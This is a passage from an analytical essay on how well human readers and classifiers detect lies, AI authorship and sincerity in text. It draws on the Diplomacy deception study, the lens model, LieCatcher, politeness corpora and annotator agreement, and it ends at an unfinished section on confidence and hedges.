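The paper doesn't give the number of false alarms, but it can be reconstructed from the F1 score of 22.5% that the researchers report for the players' detection of lies. F1 is also equal to 2 × lies caught ÷ (all lies + all messages flagged). Since 84 ÷ (207 + 166) is 22.5%, receivers must have flagged about 166 messages, of which about 124 were true. That gives the following reconstructed table:

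| | Receiver believed it | Receiver suspected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender told the truth | 2,144 | 124 | 2,268 |
| Sender lied | 165 | 42 | 207 |
| Total | 2,309 | 166 | 2,475 |

The paper's statement that humans "spot 88.3% of lies" appears to describe overall accuracy. In the reconstructed table, the players labelled 2,186 of the 2,475 messages correctly (88.3%), but caught only 42 of the 207 lies (20.3%). The table also gives the players a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for lies and truths) of 58.1%, which matches the researchers' figure. A player who marked every message as true would have had an accuracy of 91.6% without catching any lies.

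Only about a quarter of the messages that receivers suspected were actually lies. Receivers suspected about as many messages as there were lies, so too much trust doesn't seem to explain the lies they missed. They suspected 166 messages when 207 were lies. In the nine games that the researchers used to train classifiers, they suspected 566 messages when 591 were lies.

They weren't guessing, though. If the players had flagged 166 messages at random, they would have caught about 14 lies instead of 42. A fair comparison with other readers needs a measure that doesn't depend on how common lies are or how suspicious the readers are, and Bond and DePaulo use one:

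- **Odds ratio** = (lies flagged ÷ lies missed) ÷ (truths flagged ÷ truths believed). It is 1 for a reader who can't tell lies from truths, and rises as they get better at it.

Bond and DePaulo's average is 1.46. The figure is about 2.3 for the pooled judgements of Ott's three students and 4.4 for the Diplomacy players, based on the reconstructed table. By this measure the players were the best of the three groups. They caught the smallest share of lies because they flagged far fewer messages than laboratory judges do, but they also made many fewer false accusations.

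This fits Levine's view that people detect lies better when they have context. The players knew who was writing to them, what had happened between them, and what each side stood to gain. They could also compare stories. One receiver caught a player falsely denying something Turkey had reported, and could have checked the denial by talking to others.

However, the comparison is only suggestive. The 207 lies came from a few people in two games, and one unusually good or bad liar could change the result. The odds ratios for Ott's three students were 4.0, 4.4 and 1.3, so two of them did about as well as the players despite having only the text.

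### How far the game resembles ordinary correspondence

Diplomacy players know that the game rewards lying. Players in the study earned at least $40 for finishing a game, and could also earn $24 for winning and $10 for telling the most lies that others believed. They had more reason to lie, and to expect lies, than most people writing an email. The bot also asked them about every message, which should have kept them suspicious if Levine's theory is right. People reading ordinary messages might therefore catch an even smaller share of the lies.

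The $10 prize also gave senders a reason to mark true messages as lies, since receivers would probably believe those messages. Peskov and colleagues therefore kept the prize small and monitored the games, and they found that nobody marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies. None of these payments rewarded receivers for labelling messages correctly, so a busy player could mark everything as true without being paid less.

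About 80% of the players were men, and the average player had played more than 50 games. Most considered themselves better than average at lying. Experienced players may be better at catching lies than most readers, but they also faced experienced liars, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Receivers had to mark each message as either "true" or "lie", which is perhaps the most serious limitation of these figures. A receiver who saw a one-in-three chance that an ally was lying would presumably mark the message as true, but might still move an army to guard the border. The 165 lies that receivers "believed" may therefore include many that they doubted. Long messages add to the problem, because a single false sentence makes the whole message a lie, and the receiver may have been right to believe the rest.

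### Programs that judge the same messages

Peskov and colleagues' best classifier was a neural network that used each message, the conversation before it, and the difference between the two players' scores. It caught 38 of the 207 lies, and the players caught 42. The network and the players caught only 10 of the same lies, barely more than the 8 or so expected if their successes were unrelated. Together they caught 70 lies and missed the other 137.

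*PU-Lie*, a smaller classifier that Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) built for the same collection, has a macro F1 of 0.60, slightly above the players' 0.58. The researchers give no separate score for lies and don't identify the messages they tested it on, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier catches more lies than the players do.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, whether each of 1,000 messages from the collection, 80 of them lies, was deceptive. With each message, they gave it the state of the board and a prediction of the sender's next moves. Llama caught 55% of the lies, far more than the players did in their two games. But it flagged 45.5% of all the messages, including 412 true ones, so fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. Its odds ratio was about 1.5, much the same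 as the average for people in laboratory studies. A current model might do considerably better.

The same researchers also built a detector that considers whether an offer is too good to be true. It translates a proposal such as "support my army into Munich" into moves on the board. It then estimates how good the resulting positions would be for each player, using part of Cicero, an AI system that Meta trained to play Diplomacy. From these estimates it calculates three quantities:

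- **Bait** = how much the receiver would gain by accepting, if the sender kept the promise.
- **Switch** = how much worse off the receiver would be if they accepted and the sender broke the promise.
- **Edge** = how much the sender would gain by getting the receiver to accept.

A classifier then combines these quantities with the text of the message. It flagged 20 of the same 1,000 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It caught 24% of the lies, not much more than the players' 20%, but the players' false alarm rate would have produced about 50 false alarms instead of one. Lies were more common in this sample than in the whole collection (8% against 5%), and the players were judging different messages, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. In later games that included Cicero as a player, people checked the detector's accusations and confirmed 73% of them.

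Earlier classifiers also had the wording of the messages, so the improvement probably came mostly from adding information about what each player stood to gain. Relying on that information also limits which lies the detector can catch. It missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of the missed lies contained no proposal that it could translate into moves.

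## Do the features that arouse suspicion mark real lies?

Readers who have only the text of a message must judge it by cues such as length, tone and amount of detail. They may fail because they rely on cues unrelated to lying, or because liars and honest people write so similarly that no cue would help much. These two problems need different remedies, but an accuracy score can't distinguish them.

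### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist, outlined a way to separate them in 1952. In his lens model, a reader sees the author's honesty only through cues, as if through a lens. To apply the model, a researcher takes messages whose truth is known and measures two things for each cue:

- **Validity** = the correlation between the cue and actual lying.
- **Utilization** = the correlation between the cue and readers' judgements that a message is a lie.

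The researcher then uses all the cues together to predict which messages are lies, and separately to predict which messages readers will call lies. Accuracy, here the correlation between readers' judgements and actual lying, breaks down into three factors:

- **Accuracy** = predictability of lying × predictability of judgements × matching.

Each predictability is the correlation between a prediction and the actual value. Matching is the correlation between the two predictions, which is 1 if readers weigh the cues in the best proportions and −1 if they weigh them exactly backwards.

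Suppose some suppliers lie about delivery dates in their messages, and a reader has two cues to go on, missing detail and spelling mistakes. If the cues are uncorrelated, the predictability of lying from both together is the square root of the sum of their squared correlations with lying.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of missing detail | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Validity of spelling mistakes | 0 | 0 |
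| Utilization of missing detail | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utilization of spelling mistakes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Predictability of lying | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Predictability of judgements | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matching | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | **0.15** | **0.15** |

Maya's suppliers give themselves away fairly often, but she pays too much attention to their spelling. If she based her suspicions on missing detail as firmly as Tom does, her accuracy would rise to 0.25. Tom already uses the right cue. Even if he applied it with perfect consistency, he would only reach 0.3, because his suppliers are better liars. (The formula assumes that readers pick up nothing useful beyond the cues on the list.)

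### Wrong cues or weak cues?

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) combined decades of research on lie detection. They first measured how strongly 66 cues correlated with judges' suspicions, using 128 reports in which 18,837 people judged 4,638 others. People were most suspicious of someone who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Seeming ambivalent was also among the strongest cues (0.49).

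Few people mention these cues when asked how they spot a liar. In a survey covering 58 countries, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51. But eye contact correlated at only −0.15 with people's actual judgements, more weakly than most other cues. Asking readers why they distrusted a message is therefore a poor way to find out which cues they used.

Hartwig and Bond then compared these correlations with the cues' validity, which they could do for 57 cues. Several of the cues depend at least partly on wording:

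| More of this cue | Correlation with suspicion | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Plausibility | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Logical structure | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| Ambivalence or inconsistency | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| References to oneself | −0.18 | −0.01 |

In each row, people read the cue in the right direction but give it too much weight. Across all 57 cues, the correlations with suspicion were nearly three times as strong as those with lying. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.59, or 0.72 when the same studies had measured both. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that people clearly mistook for a sign of lying when it was a sign of honesty, or the reverse.

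They found an overall accuracy of 0.21, which is the product of three factors (0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93). The smallest factor, 0.36, is how well cues predict lying, so they concluded that people fail mainly because the valid cues are weak. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predicted the truth at 0.80 and accuracy averaged 0.56.

The accuracy correlation of 0.21 is higher than expected from the 54% accuracy in laboratory studies. If half the statements were lies, a single judge who got 54% right would have a correlation of only about 0.08. Many of the studies behind the 0.21 figure pooled a group's judgements of each statement, which probably explains the difference, because individual errors partly cancel out.

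The 0.93 for matching is less certain than the other numbers. Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it, so they divided 0.21 by the other two factors, which came from different sets of studies. They calculate that it would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86 if judges also picked up a little useful information from outside the listed cues. Using the median predictabilities (0.46 and 0.61) instead of the weighted averages would give 0.75. Even with these lower values, perfect matching would raise accuracy only to about 0.28, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the 0.93 being right.

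This also helps explain why training rarely makes people much better at catching lies. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond cite, judges improved slightly after learning real cues, but also after learning made-up ones. Questioning a suspect cleverly seems to work better because it makes the cues stronger. In another experiment, all the suspects had touched a briefcase, but only the liars had stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers began by revealing that they had found fingerprints, everyone had a plausible explanation. When they asked about the briefcase before mentioning the fingerprints, liars often denied having been near it.

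A reader with a finished message can't do this. Written cues may also be weaker than those in Hartwig and Bond's studies, which mostly involved speakers. Velutharambath and colleagues found no significant cues in DeFaBel. If a given kind of text has no such cues, no way of weighing them will help readers detect deception in it.

### The LieCatcher game

Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020), in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, used the same set of answers to measure which features marked lies (validity) and which features people treated as signs of lying (utilization). The answers came from 122 hours of English-language interviews between 340 native speakers of American English or Mandarin. Each person gave true answers to 24 questions about their life, then prepared false answers to a random half of them. Pairs of strangers interviewed each other and earned money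 for getting away with lies and for catching them.

When asked about their father's job, one person stumbled, said they never really knew how to describe it, and then said he worked with computers, which was true. Another said their father was a government official, which was a lie.

The researchers built these answers into an online game called LieCatcher. Players on Mechanical Turk read a question, listened to the recorded answer and chose "Truth" or "Lie". Half the answers in each game were true. The 431 players judged 5,340 answers, with three players judging each, and were right 49.93% of the time. When all three agreed, they were right 50.75% of the time. Players also showed the usual truth bias, with at least two of the three choosing "Truth" for 70% of the answers.

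Chen and colleagues then compared the features of answers that most players believed with those of answers that most disbelieved, and did the same for true and false answers. They found 31 features associated with mistrust, 20 of which were also associated with lying, and in the same direction.

That match is surprisingly good for people who did no better than chance. But the researchers counted a feature if the difference was statistically significant, and with 5,340 answers even a tiny difference can be significant. Players could be right about the direction of most cues and still gain almost nothing from them, which fits Hartwig and Bond's explanation.

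### Separating the words from the voice

The players heard the answers, so some of these cues don't exist in writing. Sorting the 31 features by type shows that most of the mismatches were in the voice:

| Type of feature | Associated with mistrust | Of these, associated with lying in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 15 | 13 |
| Hesitation and repetition | 5 | 4 |
| Voice | 11 | 3 |

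Players distrusted answers that were long, specific or full of hedges like "sort of", and all three features were more common in lies. They believed answers with vivid words, which were more common in truths. They also believed answers with pleasant wording, but this had no connection with honesty. Words such as "always" and "never" were more common in true answers, and liars gave more unusual answers than honest people did, but neither cue affected the players' judgements.

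The 13 out of 15 for wording somewhat overstates the players' skill. The features include the number of sentences, words, verbs and nouns, which all increase with length, so several of the 13 are nearly the same finding. The players were also responding to the voice, and people who hedge may sound hesitant too.

Some cues also reverse between settings. In these interviews, lies were longer and more specific than truths, whereas in the studies that Hartwig and Bond combined, lies were less detailed. Perhaps an honest person can answer a question about their father's job in a few words, while a liar feels a need to add support. A reader who learned from the combined studies that detail is a sign of honesty would be misled in these interviews.

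With the voice, players tended to believe people who spoke quickly, although speed had no connection with lying. They also tended to believe answers that reached a higher pitch, and these were more often lies. Response delay was the strongest hesitation cue to mistrust but was not a reliable sign of lying. (The researchers measured it differently for the two comparisons, because the players' recordings left out the silence after the question.)

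Interviewers' judgements are recipient labels, whereas the players' are third-party labels. Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg (2018), in *Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues*, studied which vocal features interviewers heard as truthful or deceptive, and how this varied with gender and native language. They also compared the voices of liars and truth-tellers and, according to Chen and colleagues, found that peaks in pitch and loudness were higher in lies. These features are all vocal, so the findings don't show how people judge writing. Readers lose these cues but also avoid being misled by them, which may partly explain why people reading transcripts do about as well as people who can hear the speaker.

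After the game, the players described their strategies. Nearly half said they had relied on the sound of the voice, and almost a third on delays in answering. None of the 19 strategies was associated with better accuracy. Players who said they judged by the speaker's confidence were about three percentage points less accurate than average, but with 19 comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. Players who took longer to decide were more suspicious but no more accurate.

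### Predicting who will be believed

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the 1,762 answers that all three players believed from the 427 that all three disbelieved. It reached a macro F1 of 66.1%, compared with 45% for random guessing. Leaving out answers that players disagreed on probably made the task easier.

The researchers trained the classifier on the players' opinions and scored it against them, so its score measures how well it predicted those opinions, regardless of whether the answers were true. The opinions were right only 50.75% of the time, so even a classifier that predicted them perfectly would be almost useless for catching lies.

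The researchers trained a classifier on the true labels, using the same kinds of features, and its F1 was only 55.5%. They hadn't tuned it for the task, and they report that earlier work reached 69.8% with more data and a better-suited model. The interviews therefore contain some signs of lying, although these didn't help the players.

Any classifier trained on crowd annotators' labels of deceptiveness has the same limitation, because a high score means only that it imitates the annotators well. Such a classifier could help someone, including a liar, predict how a message will come across. The lies that players believed had fewer sentences and fewer hesitations than the lies they caught.

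### Cues to text written by a language model

Recent studies of how people read text from language models have mostly tested whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it. That is a separate question from whether the text is deceptive, since machine-written messages can be accurate and people can lie. The lens model also applies to judgments of authorship, but it reveals a different problem there.

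People are often no better at telling AI-written text from human writing than at catching lies. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a 2026 study of suspicion in book reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged the authorship of people's descriptions of themselves and were right 50–52% of the time. Unlike with lies, though, good cues exist. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* cites studies in which statistical analysis of writing style separated human from machine text almost perfectly, in both English and Japanese. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that members of the public did badly at judging the same Japanese texts that the researchers had analysed statistically. In the lens model's terms, these readers are like Maya.

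Some readers notice a valid cue but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a machine. They found the machine's text easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. This tendency was weaker among participants who got feedback on their answers.

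Other common cues are unreliable. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, summarises earlier findings that people wrongly take first-person pronouns and personal experiences as signs of a human author. Readers of health advice in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) often treated emotion the same way. But surface features can also help. In *A moral Turing test*, people had a weak ability to recognise machine-written moral arguments, and a text's length, typos and use of the first person affected how often they succeeded.

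People who often use ChatGPT for writing are much better than others at recognising text it wrote. The signs they described in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) include faultless grammar, overly formal and tidy quotations, and optimistic conclusions. So practice seems to help people identify authorship, where the cues are strong, far more than it helps them detect lies.

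But such cues may not last. The frequent users in 2025 thought machine text tended to avoid dashes. By 2026, some readers in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) considered the long dash a classic sign of AI. Readers in that study relied on general beliefs like this for 10 of their 30 guesses about which translation was the machine's, and only five of those 10 were right.

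## Do annotators agree about politeness and sincerity, and what does agreement prove?

Annotators agree moderately well about how polite a message is and less well about whether its author is sincere. Researchers usually can't check these labels against ground truth, and they often cite agreement as the main evidence that the labels are good.

### Rating requests for politeness

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Politeness Corpus, then the largest collection of texts labelled for politeness. It contains 10,957 requests. Wikipedia editors wrote 4,353 of them to one another, and the other 6,604 come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers chose requests because they impose on the other person, and people use politeness to soften this.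 Every request is two sentences long and ends with a question, so length can't affect the ratings much.

Mechanical Turk workers rated the requests in batches of 13, imagining that a co-worker had emailed each one. Five people rated each request, using a slider that ran from "very impolite" to "very polite". All the workers lived in the United States and had done a paraphrasing task that tested how carefully they read. The researchers excluded workers whose ratings were uniform or looked random.

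Some people rate everything generously and others hardly move the slider, so the researchers converted each worker's ratings to a common scale:

- **Normalised rating** = (rating − the worker's average rating) ÷ the standard deviation of the worker's ratings.

If one worker rates three requests 70, 80 and 90 out of 100, and another rates them 20, 40 and 60, normalisation turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. A request's politeness score is the average of its five normalised ratings. A positive score therefore means that raters found the request more polite than the others they saw, but not necessarily that they found it polite.

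The researchers present agreement as a chart, which shows that pairs of raters agreed clearly more than chance would predict. One can estimate the typical correlation between two raters from the spread of the scores:

- **Variance of the average of five ratings** = (1 + 4 × correlation between two raters) ÷ 5.

The scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, so their variance is 0.49 and the correlation between two people's ratings of the same request is about 0.36. Because 0.7 is rounded, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.45. Two people therefore agree only loosely. Averaging improves agreement a lot, and by the same reasoning the averages of two separate groups of five would correlate at about 0.74.

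The politeness scores also vary with wording as linguists would expect. Requests containing thanks scored 0.87 on average. Requests with "could you" or "would you" scored 0.47, compared with 0.09 for "can you" or "will you". Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence scored as polite (0.49), but those with "please" at the start, where it tends to introduce an order, scored as rude (−0.30). These patterns provide some evidence that the ratings measure politeness, which agreement alone would not.

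### Leaving out the middle

An average of five ratings can only be extreme if most of the raters lean the same way. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues divided the requests into quarters by score and counted how often all five raters put a request on the same side of the line between polite and impolite:

| Quarter of requests | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
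| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

Overall, the five raters were unanimous on about 31% of the Wikipedia requests and 23% of the others. When the requests were sorted by score, the raters were unanimous in the middle two quarters about as often as five tossed coins land the same way (6%). Sorting exaggerates the contrast between quarters. But when the researchers replaced the ratings with random ones, unanimity stayed below 20% in every quarter, so sorting alone doesn't explain the agreement in the top and bottom quarters.

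The researchers then trained classifiers on only the quarter of requests rated most polite, labeled "polite", and the quarter rated least polite, labeled "impolite". The better classifier used individual words and a list of politeness markers. It correctly labeled about 84% of the Wikipedia requests and 78% of the Stack Exchange ones. For comparison, the researchers collected three new ratings of each request. Their average matched the original label 87% of the time for Wikipedia and 81% for Stack Exchange.

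All four figures describe the easier half of the corpus. Someone who runs the classifier on every request that arrives will also feed it the middling ones, where raters barely agree on what the right label is. Suppose new raters matched the original label for 60% of the middling requests. Human accuracy on all the Wikipedia requests would then be about 73% instead of 87%, and the classifier's accuracy would presumably fall too. The classifier might still come close to human performance, since both would be doing a harder task. (It did worse when the researchers trained it on one website and tested it on the other, with 68% on Stack Exchange and 75% on Wikipedia.)

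Dropping the middle half is reasonable for finding out which phrases mark politeness, but researchers who reuse the data may drop it too. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) trains and tests on the same outer quarters so that its results can be compared directly with earlier ones. Keeping all the texts and reporting accuracy separately for agreed and disputed ones would be more informative. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does this in an evaluation of AI models on subjective content.

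### Do raters' backgrounds matter?

A rater who gives high scores may just use the slider differently, as normalising assumes, or may really find the messages more polite. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) tested whether such differences are related to people's backgrounds. For their POPQUORN dataset, they recruited a sample designed to match the US population in sex, age and race. For politeness, 506 people rated 3,718 workplace emails from 1 to 5, as if a colleague had sent them. Of these emails, 1,372 came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and the other 2,346 were Enron emails that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Each email got about seven ratings, and alpha was 0.43.

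The original emails averaged 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6. That difference of 0.8 gives a sense of scale for the effects of background, which Pei and Jurgens estimated by comparing ratings of the same email:

| Comparison | Difference in rating | As a share of the 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–54 rather than 18–25 | +0.31 | 38% |
| Black rather than Asian | +0.19 | 24% |
| College degree rather than high school | −0.15 | 18% |
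| White rather than Asian | +0.06 | 8% |
| Woman rather than man | −0.04 | 5% |

Each of these demographic effects is much smaller than the effect of rewriting the email, but they can add up. If the effects are additive, as in the researchers' model, a 52-year-old Black man with a high school education would rate an email about 0.7 points higher than a 20-year-old Asian woman with a college degree.

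These differences are probably less certain than the researchers' significance tests suggest. Each person rated about 50 emails, but the model only adjusts for differences between emails, so it treats one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 people. The age effect also falls from 0.29 for people aged 25–29 to 0.08 for those aged 30–34, then rises to 0.17 for those aged 35–39, which looks more like the habits of a few individuals than an effect of age.

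Raters' demographics, such as age and race, also explain little of their disagreement. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated that demographics account for 1.4% of the variation in these politeness ratings, and that demographics and the email together account for 45.4%. They suggest that personality, beliefs and personal experience contribute to the rest. Some of it could also be carelessness.

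Pei and Jurgens regard many of these disagreements as valid differences in view. That seems right for politeness, which is largely a matter of how a message comes across.

Readers can't infer much about sincerity from a politeness label. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), recent linguistic models explain polite language as a compromise between being accurate, making the listener feel good, and seeming both kind and honest.

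### Sincerity in congressional hearings

Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021), in *Did they answer?*, asked people to judge sincerity directly. They used transcripts of 20 US congressional hearings from 2013 to 2019, each with a single witness, and took the first 50 questions and responses from each. Workers on Mechanical Turk read five exchanges at a time, in order. For each response, they first chose what the witness had done and then what the witness intended by it:

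| What the witness did | Sincere intent | Insincere intent |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | To answer directly | To sway opinion by saying more than necessary |
| Answered only partly, or answered a different question | To correct the question | To dodge the question |
| Said they couldn't answer | Honest | Lying |

To qualify for the task, workers had to identify correctly what the witness had done in some clear cases. For the intent, they only had to write an explanation consistent with their choice. 68 workers provided 6,207 judgements of the 1,000 responses, and four of them labelled half of the data.

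Agreement between workers (alpha) was 0.65 on what the witness did and 0.38 on the intent. Workers disagreed about the combined label for 53.5% of the responses, even after the researchers disregarded labels that only one worker had chosen. In one hearing, a congressman asked Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's algorithms and people interested in violence, and Zuckerberg asked him to repeat the question. Workers could agree that he hadn't answered, but one thought he hadn't understood and another thought he was stalling.

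Annotators might believe witnesses because they like them. To check this, Ferracane and colleagues had annotators rate their feelings towards the witness after each batch of five exchanges. Grouping annotators who had the same feelings raised agreement only slightly. The correlation ratio between feelings and intent labels, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.34, so one accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other (0.34 squared).

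Even that figure may overstate how far prior feelings shaped the labels. Workers reported their feelings after labelling the exchanges, and 59% of those who did more than one batch changed their feelings at some point. One explained that something the witness said had given them "a different attitude towards him". So a worker who called a witness evasive may have come to dislike him because he seemed evasive. Workers also sometimes chose a label that went against their feelings.

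The wording of the responses was a poor guide to intent. Direct answers often contained words like "yes", but supposedly honest failures to answer had the same most typical words as supposedly lying ones. Workers who disagreed sometimes quoted the same passage in their explanations. One wrote that a witness "wants to clarify what happened", while another wrote that he went off on a tangent to "clarify" the situation.

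Nobody in this study knows which witnesses were sincere, so agreement among the workers doesn't prove they were right. In one exchange, a politician asks whether the witness spoke to a company's CEO immediately. The witness replies, "We shut down the app. We demanded", and the transcript breaks off with a dash. All six workers labelled this a dodge, including those who liked the witness. But Ferracane and colleagues note that such dashes mark interruptions, so the witness may have been about to answer.

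### What the authors meant

In *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) surveyed 9,174 people who had started a conversation in the public comments on Facebook pages, and 7,129 people who had replied to someone else's opening comment. The first group rated how far they had been trying to share a fact, share an opinion, seek information, seek opinions or make a joke. The second group rated how far they thought the opening commenter had been trying to do each of these. Both groups used a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("definitely").

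Readers saw more opinions than authors said they intended. The average rating for sharing an opinion was 3.8 among readers and 3.4 among authors. Readers also gave higher ratings for seeking information (2.7 against 2.4) and seeking opinions (2.8 against 2.4), but not for sharing facts. Phrases like "in fact" were slightly more common when authors intended to share a fact, but readers were no more likely to perceive one. (In the Stanford corpus, similar phrases went with lower politeness scores.)

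Too few people responded for the researchers to get both sides of the same conversation, so authors and readers were describing different comments. The averages show that readers and authors differ overall, but not how often a reader misunderstood a particular author. Authors may also flatter themselves by remembering an opinion as a fact.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether readers' labels could replace authors' labels for training a classifier. They scored classifiers by the following measure:

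- **AUC** = the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comment that has the goal than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Goal the author reported | Trained on authors' labels | Trained on readers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a fact | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Seeking information | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sharing an opinion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Seeking opinions | 0.72 | 0.68 |

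Readers' labels did only slightly worse. For goals like these, readers' impressions are a usable substitute for asking the author. This probably isn't true for deception, because someone who wants to deceive has to hide that goal, while someone who wants information usually makes that obvious in order to get it.

For some purposes, readers' impressions are also more useful to measure than writers' intentions. Chang and colleagues looked at comments whose writers meant to share a fact rather than an opinion. The more strongly a classifier predicted that readers would take such a comment as an opinion, the more uncivil the rest of the conversation tended to be. A moderator who wants to predict an argument may therefore care more about how a comment comes across than about what its writer meant.

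### Unanimous and wrong

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong about every message. Suppose three raters read five well-written lies and five honest messages that are hesitant and badly spelled. All three think that liars write badly, so they call the lies truthful and the honest messages lies. Alpha is 1, and their accuracy is zero. If they had read only the five lies, they would still have agreed 100% of the time, but alpha would be undefined, because no disagreement is expected by chance when raters use only one label.

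Now suppose three other raters judge the same ten messages, and each makes two mistakes, missing one lie and wrongly accusing one honest author. No two of them make the same mistake. They are unanimous on only four messages and split two to one on the other six:

| | First three raters | Second three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on which all three agree | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Alpha | 1 | 0.23 |
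| Accuracy of each rater | 0% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 0% | 100% |

A researcher without author labels would see only the first two rows, and would prefer the first group.

Measurement specialists call a label reliable if it is consistent and valid if it is correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue against treating agreement as evidence of validity, because annotators can share the same flawed assumptions or misread vague instructions in the same way. The LieCatcher players, for example, were right only about half the time even when all three agreed.

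Low agreement doesn't prove that labels are bad. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that it can reflect real ambiguity in the texts. Agreement scores can also be low because a label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four sets of labels in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Annotators agreed more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45.

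Agreement is still worth measuring, because raters whose labels are completely unrelated are unlikely to all be judging the same property of the text. High agreement rules that problem out, but it doesn't show which property they are judging. When they rate sincerity, they may just be judging how sincere the text sounds.

### Majority votes and label distributions

When raters disagree, researchers can keep the label that most of them chose or the whole distribution, such as "three of five found this polite". Harvey and colleagues note that the majority label is sometimes called a "silver label", as opposed to the "gold" labels that experts supply. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for keeping the distribution because the same request can seem polite to one person and neutral to another. A model trained only on majority labels learns to make confident predictions even on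 cases where people disagree.

Whether to use the majority vote or the full distribution of politeness ratings depends on what the labels are for. A majority vote suits a single decision under a shared standard, such as whether an email breaks a company's rules on courtesy. It also helps when disagreement comes mostly from careless clicks, which tend to cancel out. The distribution is better when readers really differ and the minority matters. For example, if 30% of raters find a notice rude, sending it to 10,000 customers would annoy about 3,000 of them, even though the majority label is "polite".

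That estimate assumes that there are enough raters and that they resemble the customers. With five raters per text, a distribution is very rough. If half of all readers would find a request rude, five raters would split 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that label variation includes both noise and real differences, and that researchers who keep distributions tend to overlook the noise.

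Neither method recovers what an author believed. In principle, voting could help. If 101 readers each judged a message correctly 54% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. But the readers see the same words and share many ideas about how liars write, so their errors are related. Adding readers then gives a more precise estimate of how the message comes across to people, whether or not they are right about it.

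A distribution of votes has the same limitation, although it looks more like a probability. If nine in ten raters think Tom sincerely admires Maya's bakery plan, the chance that he does isn't necessarily 90%. To estimate that chance, one would need other messages labeled by their authors, to check how often the author was sincere when nine in ten raters thought so. The same applies to votes on whether a message is sycophantic or its author is confident.

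Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared outsiders' majority votes on the emotions in social media posts with the writers' own labels. The 123 writers submitted 729 of their posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed, or "neutral" if none. Six outsiders then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

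When the outsiders resembled the author, their majority vote had an average recall of 29% and precision of 38% across the emotions. When they differed from the author, recall was 24% and precision 36%. Voting may have lowered recall, because it drops any emotion that only one of three outsiders noticed. Choosing from 28 labels is also harder than choosing between "sincere" and "insincere", so these figures don't translate directly into accuracy about lies. But a majority vote should be even less reliable as a guide to what liars believe, because they have a reason to hide it, while most of these authors presumably had no reason to hide what they felt.

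## Does a confident message come from a confident author?

Tom's "I am sure it will work" can sound confident to a reader (*perceived confidence*) whether or not he thinks the bakery is likely to succeed (*belief*). A third kind of confidence, *commitment*, is how firmly he would defend the sentence if Maya challenged it.

If Tom is sincere, the three usually rise and fall together. But a shy expert can be certain of something and still write "I think", and a barrister can firmly defend a client she believes is guilty. A liar tries to sound sure of a claim he believes is false. Readers can only observe how the text sounds, so their impressions are a guide to the author's belief only if the wording reflects that belief.

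### What readers take hedges to mean

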